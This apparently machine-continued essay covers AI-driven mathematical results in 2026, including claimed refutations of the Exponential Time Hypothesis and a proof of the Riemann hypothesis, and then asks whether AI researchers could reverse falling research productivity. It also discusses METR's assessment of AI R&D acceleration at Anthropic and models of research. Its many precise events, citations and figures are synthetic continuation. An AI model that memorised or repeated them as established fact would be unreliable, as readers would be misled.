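In at least one case, people had been stuck on one route to a proof. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is the question of whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the version for whole numbers in 1970, but they could not extend the result to fractions because nobody knew how to define the whole numbers within the fractions using a suitable kind of formula. The model's 62-page proof avoids that step.

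### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, AI refuted a hypothesis that was based largely on human failure. This was the clearest test of what such failure shows. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The problem is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies every condition.

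Checking every possible choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. An algorithm that takes 1.3ⁿ steps, close to the best that people had achieved, would need about 250 billion. But its running time still doubles whenever the formula gains two or three variables.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, puts a limit on such improvements. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, where c is greater than zero and the same for every algorithm. Researchers might find an algorithm whose running time doubles only with every five extra variables, or even every 100, but under the hypothesis they could not keep raising that number forever.

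People had tried hard to find that point. Paturi himself helped to design a faster algorithm, described in *An Improved Exponential-Time Algorithm for k-SAT* (Paturi, Pudlák and colleagues, 2005). It first derives extra conditions from the formula, then searches for a solution with a simple randomised procedure. At the time, it was the fastest known randomised method for several versions of the problem, but its running time was still exponential. In the April 2026 lecture *Boolean Satisfiability*, Hirsch still asked how far anyone could reduce the exponent.

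Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that breaks the supposed limit. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is roughly

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c above zero, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps. It also counts the solutions instead of only determining whether one exists. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that one of its Claude models found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies released proofs in Lean.

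By the time Fortnow's post appeared, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A month later, Cook (2026) described another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Researchers could follow and improve the argument almost at once, which suggests that they had missed it because it was hard to find rather than too hard to understand.

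The discovery has no immediate practical use. If K is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new algorithm would be faster than one that takes 1.3ⁿ steps only for formulas with more than 10¹⁷⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Computer scientists had also used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those conclusions may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

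### How much does human failure show?

AI broke two other supposed limits on running time at about the same time. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The table compares what researchers believed about the running times with what AI found.

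| Problem | Steps people thought necessary | Steps in the 2026 algorithm | Steps certainly necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | about n² | about n^1.9992 | n |
| All-pairs shortest paths | about n³ | about n^2.9995 | n² |
| 3-SAT | 2^(cn) for some fixed c above 0 | 2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n)) | n |

The last column gives a true limit, because an algorithm needs time to read the input and write the answer. Nobody had proved the limits in the second column.

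The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing the three conjectures two years earlier, in a note he later published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The note lists the fact that many people had tried and failed, followed by his own opinion. He had a reason he found more compelling for P ≠ NP, the still-open conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time bounded by a fixed power of n. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also solve every other problem in a very large class. He wished for an equally strong reason to believe the other three conjectures, but had none.

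A failed search is strong evidence that something does not exist only if people would probably have found it otherwise. Suppose researchers in 1999 gave a 50 percent probability that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists. If they had a 90 percent chance of finding it within 27 years, assuming it exists, their failure should have lowered that probability to 9 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, the probability should have fallen only to 47 percent. Gasarch's conjectures suggest that the chance of finding such an algorithm was much lower than computer scientists assumed.

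People's failure to make progress was still some evidence of a limit. Gasarch was right about one of the four conjectures that AI has settled. He believed the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many problems are hard to compute, and AI proved it. The new algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths barely improve on the old ones. For a list of a billion numbers, the smaller exponent saves less than 2 percent of the steps in 3SUM. A real limit could lie just below the one people believed in, and Gasarch suggests replacing n² with a new conjectured limit of n^1.5, "at least until AI" beats that too.

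OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 problems, but this is also weak evidence that they have no solution, because most attempts were short.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the problem of understanding

The most famous result of the year concerned prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that tightly limits how much the number of primes below any number x can differ from a standard estimate. A partial result in the October release limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). For primes below 10²⁴, that allows an error of about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis would allow only about 10¹².

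On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had discovered a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking programs.

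Unlike the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this proof has no version that people can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. A shorter proof may exist, but for now mathematicians don't know why the proven hypothesis is true.

Whether such a proof counts as a full discovery depends on what mathematics is for. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. On this view, a count of solved problems, like a count of patents, can rise much faster than the thing it is supposed to measure.

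OpenAI partly agrees. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it describes its manuscripts as a form of raw research data and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

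### A large stock or a single harvest?

AI's results rule out the idea that long-open problems were generally exhausted, but they don't show how many more discoveries are within reach. There may be a very large stock that people missed because searching took too much effort, and AI may have only started on it. Alternatively, mathematicians may have built up powerful methods over decades without having time to try them on every problem, and AI may have already found most of what those methods could reach.

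Some evidence suggests that AI was harvesting results from existing methods. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis introduced a new technique, but according to its manuscript, the main contribution was making two existing methods compatible. The model also solved most of its problems quickly or not at all, as one would expect if it was picking the easiest ones. But such a harvest could last a long time, because a thousand methods can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, although most combinations would be useless.

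The October results also built on each other, which counts against the idea that AI made a one-time gain from results that were already within reach. The proof about equations in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers in the release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. If each discovery makes others easier, AI is adding to the supply of reachable results as well as using it up.

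OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. When separate groups make the same discovery, it can be a sign that few discoveries remain, but both companies were working on the same famous problems, so this overlap is only weak evidence of that.

It would help to know which problems AI cannot solve. The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, wrote in September that AI had "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas. Mathematicians used to find promising problems by looking slightly beyond the reach of known methods, but AI can now solve so many problems that this approach no longer works. Tao had no doubt that hard problems still exist, because difficulty has no upper limit and some problems cannot be settled by any method. But he saw no clear boundary between problems that are feasible for AI and those that are too hard for it, which he blamed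 partly on the speed of change and partly on AI companies' refusal to disclose their failures.

The rate of results over the next few years could help to separate the two readings, but only if researchers allow for better models and more computing. Progress from February to October came largely from stronger models, so a high rate in 2027 could mean either that many problems were already within the October model's reach or that a newer model could solve problems the October model couldn't. A fairer test would be to run the October model again on the 3,600 or so remaining problems with ten times as much computing. Progress on only 30 more would suggest that the model had already found most of what it could, while progress on 1,000 would mean that the first run had found only a small part of it.

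The rate could also fall for reasons unrelated to the stock of remaining discoveries. Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising problems secret. If they do, AI will have fewer good problems to work on, and the number of results could fall even if discoveries were not running out.

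### Why this cannot settle the question for technology

Even a steady flow of theorems for centuries would not show that technology has no ceiling. Mathematicians can always pose new and harder problems, but useful machines must obey physical laws, which may allow only a limited range of capabilities however many theorems people prove. For example, new theorems could not improve a motor that was already perfect.

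Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so it avoids much of the delay in other research. AI could therefore run out of theorems it can prove while most of technology remains unexplored, or keep proving theorems long after technology has stopped improving.

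## Would AI researchers reverse the fall in research productivity?

Whether AI can raise research productivity outside mathematics depends on why productivity fell. AI could remove some of the causes and compensate for others, but if the number of possible discoveries is finite, AI can't increase it.

### What copying changes

AI could help most with the burden of knowledge. If learning chemistry takes 10 years, 1,000 new chemists need 10,000 years of training between them, whereas a company can train one AI system and copy it 1,000 times. One system can also know many fields, which reduces the need for teams of specialists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an AI system could spend the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics that is five years old.

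Removing the burden completely would not reverse the fall. US research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, and even on the most pessimistic assumptions about training and teamwork, the burden accounts for only a 3.6-fold fall.

Copying also prevents the fall in average ability that occurs when a profession expands. Ekerdt and Wu estimated that the average ability of American researchers roughly halved as their numbers grew, but the thousandth copy of an AI system is as able as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that λ, the exponent on research effort, should be closer to 1 for AI researchers than for people. But copies with the same training may have the same ideas. If 1,000 of them propose the same experiment, 999 of the proposals add nothing, so λ could be lower than for people.

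AI researchers would do much less about weak markets, since farmers can ignore better seeds whoever bred them.

### Outnumbering harder ideas

AI researchers would also face fishing out, but adding more of them would be much easier than adding people. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the example of computer chips, where research effort had to grow 18-fold over four decades to sustain Moore's law. They argue that once AI systems match human researchers, a company could increase the number it runs about 20-fold within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

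They also estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, so an 18-fold increase at the same cost would take little more than a year. But this growth rate includes a 2.5-fold annual rise in hardware spending, so they acknowledge that the true figure may be lower. Without the extra spending, better chips and algorithms cut the cost of a given task to about a quarter each year, and the 18-fold increase would take about two years.

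More AI researchers can offset fishing out only while there are discoveries left to make. Suppose β is 3 and λ is 1, so that multiplying technology by m takes m³ times the cumulative research. A thousandfold rise in cumulative research then makes technology ten times as good. If there is a ceiling at three times the present level, the same research makes it only three times as good. The table compares the two cases, using the simplest bounded growth equation for the case with a ceiling.

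| Cumulative research, relative to today | Technology without a ceiling | Technology with a ceiling at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 3.0 |

After a tenfold rise in research, the two cases differ by only about 12 percent, which would be hard to detect in TFP data, but after a thousandfold rise the difference would be obvious. AI researchers could therefore reveal within years a ceiling that human researchers would take centuries to notice, if nothing else slowed the research down.

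Adding AI researchers would also exhaust a finite stock of ideas sooner. If technology now improves by 1 percent a year under this ceiling, today's number of researchers would need almost 1,800 years to reach 90 percent of the ceiling. A thousand times as many researchers would need less than two years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much research it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. They use the unbounded equation with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, and assume that research effort normally grows by 4 percent a year, which makes technology grow by 1.25 percent. To make technology grow ten times as fast immediately, research effort must jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. Effort must then grow by 40 percent a year to maintain that pace as ideas become harder to find. Together, the initial jump and ten years of growth multiply research effort roughly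 600-fold.

Their conservative scenario has far more research than this. In the decade after AI systems match human researchers, total research effort grows 10 million-fold. Technology becomes about 50 times as good, which would take more than 300 years at the normal rate of progress.

The calculation assumes that technology does not reach a ceiling first. At 1.25 percent a year, a century of progress makes technology about 3.5 times as good. If the ceiling were three times the present level, no number of AI researchers could produce a century of progress in a decade.

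Even without a ceiling, progress per unit of research effort would keep falling. At the end of the accelerated decade, technology would be growing ten times as fast with about 620 times the effort, so each unit of effort would produce about 1/62 as much progress as before.

Progress per dollar could rise at the same time. The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by wages, so an AI system that did the work of ten people for one person's wage would count as one researcher. If wages stayed the same and spending doubled while growth rose tenfold, measured research productivity would rise fivefold. The increase would come entirely from cheaper research labor, but it would look as though ideas had become easier to find.

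### Research as a search over combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model research as a search over combinations of existing ideas. (Agrawal also worked on the study of Soviet mathematics.) If A is the number of existing ideas, there are 2^A − 1 ways to combine one or more of them. Researchers can search only some of these, and the model gives the size of the searchable part as

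J = (2^(φA) − 1) / φ

where φ measures how quickly the searchable part grows as the total grows. With 20 ideas, there are about a million combinations. If φ is close to zero, researchers can search only about 14 of them. If φ is 0.1 they can search 30, and if it is 0.5, more than 2,000.

A small improvement in the ability to search could therefore have an enormous effect, especially when there are many ideas to combine. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless keep φ close to zero, because they consider it trivial to produce explosive growth in such models. They would regard even a rise in economic growth from 2 to 4 percent a year as transformational.

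Most of the million combinations could be worthless, so the model is compatible with a technological ceiling. Some discoveries may also need concepts that no combination of existing ideas contains. Genewein and colleagues doubt that an AI system trained only on science from before Newton could reach general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If present systems can't form new concepts from raw observations, they could stop making progress while many discoveries remained.

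Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages. Scientists find a question, think of an idea that might answer it, design something to test and then test it. The expected number of discoveries per scientist in a given period is

chance of finding a question × chance of finding an idea × chance that a test succeeds × tests per scientist

AI has helped most with designs. Suppose one in 1,000 candidate molecules works as a drug, so chemists test about 1,000 on average to find one. If AI raises the success rate to one in ten, they need only about ten tests and become 100 times as productive. But once the success rate reaches 100 percent, better designs bring no further gain, and the rate of discovery depends on how quickly the laboratory can run tests.

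Some laboratories may already be moving in this direction. The AI system GNoME predicted the stability of more than two million possible crystal structures and identified 380,000 as stable, far more than chemists could quickly make and examine. Agrawal and colleagues also cite a study by Cavalli, which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after the arrival of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because they needed people to check and interpret its predictions.

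Their model also assumes that human judgement will remain essential for roughly the next decade. In mathematics, this assumption soon became outdated. In March 2026 they wrote that a human researcher must still supply the high-level intuition to guide an AI system towards a proof. By October, OpenAI had obtained most of its several hundred results with a single prompt each.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

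AI companies use their own systems heavily and can run most of their experiments on computers, so AI should speed up their research sooner than most other kinds. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the study with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

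Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but considers this share very uncertain.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so it may not apply to more complicated work.

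METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

The acceleration may also have a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI systems were not yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, and may reflect the same one-time boost from reasoning training. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, one might expect the best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024,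 but they are not.

#### Speed and productivity

Research productivity does not rise if spending grows as fast as progress does. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

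(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles a company's effective labour and the company also doubles its computing power, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it only 46 percent faster. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute researchers use to test ideas.

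Anthropic's own safety policy makes a similar distinction. Its threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing or other inputs. Based on METR's report, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the study. A few days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

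Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The new model scored above the steady upward trend in an internal index of capability, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

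AI may also reduce the number of experiments researchers need. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 human experts. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. This is better evidence of higher research productivity than a faster rate of progress would be, because it compares results with the resources used. But it covers only experiments that run on computers, and it leaves out the cost of developing the model.

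### More papers on fewer topics

AI can make individual scientists more productive while narrowing what they study as a group. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 percent with the adoption of AI.

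AI may not have caused the difference in output, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Most of the papers also predate today's AI systems. Still, a narrower range of research topics could easily make discoveries seem scarcer than they are. If AI draws researchers towards topics with plenty of data, they will duplicate more of each other's work and find less that is new, even though many discoveries remain in neglected topics.

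Ideas from AI can also look better on paper than they prove to be in practice. In a 2024 experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts in language technology rated research proposals without knowing who had written them, and judged AI's proposals more novel than those by people. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a proposal. The ratings of AI's ideas then fell much more than those of human ideas, which eliminated AI's earlier advantage. The ideas came from a model that is now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows why a count of proposed ideas is a poor measure of research.

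### Why a shortage of experiments can look like a ceiling

In a 2026 study by Google and MIT, many researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If AI produces hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, further improvements in AI may lead to few additional discoveries.

How serious this problem is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version of their model in which total research effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is the amount of thinking and P is the amount of physical work and equipment. In this version, a millionfold increase in C raises total effort about 16,000-fold, even if P stays the same.

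A model in which every project needs a fixed amount of experimental work gives a very different answer. If experiments take 30 percent of the time and AI does everything else instantly, research becomes only 3.3 times as fast. Agrawal and colleagues cite a model of automation by Jones and Tonetti in which slow tasks similarly limit the gains from speeding up others. In that model, growth eventually accelerates, but after 20 years output is only 4 percent higher than with a constant growth rate.

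MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the limit to be less severe than this. AI researchers could get more from old data, replace some experiments with simulations and put enormous effort into planning the rest. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could also advance quickly while others lagged. These are good reasons to expect more than a 3.3-fold gain in some fields, but they don't show that thinking can replace experiments as easily as the first formula implies.

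A shortage of experiments could produce the same fall in research productivity as a ceiling. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year. Its chemists propose 100, of which 10 prove correct. AI then proposes 10,000 and selects the best 100, of which 50 prove correct. Discoveries have risen fivefold, but even with 100 times as much AI effort, they could at most double, to 100. Anyone who divided progress by AI effort would find that research productivity had collapsed and β had risen steeply, as would also happen near a ceiling.

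The laboratory's records could help distinguish the two explanations. If the field were close to a ceiling, most tests would fail or bring only tiny improvements, and a second laboratory would add little. If the laboratory were limited by how many experiments it could run, tests would keep succeeding and a second laboratory would roughly double the number of discoveries. A backlog of untested hypotheses is weaker evidence by itself, because AI can produce any number of worthless ones. Testing a random sample of the backlog would show how many were worth pursuing.

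More laboratories can't shorten an experiment that takes a fixed time. Genewein and colleagues give chemical reaction rates as an example of a physical delay that faster thinking does not remove. As in Zeira's model of innovation, such delays would limit the rate of growth but not the level of technology. Adding AI researchers would then have no effect on growth, just as it would at a technological ceiling, but technology would still be improving.
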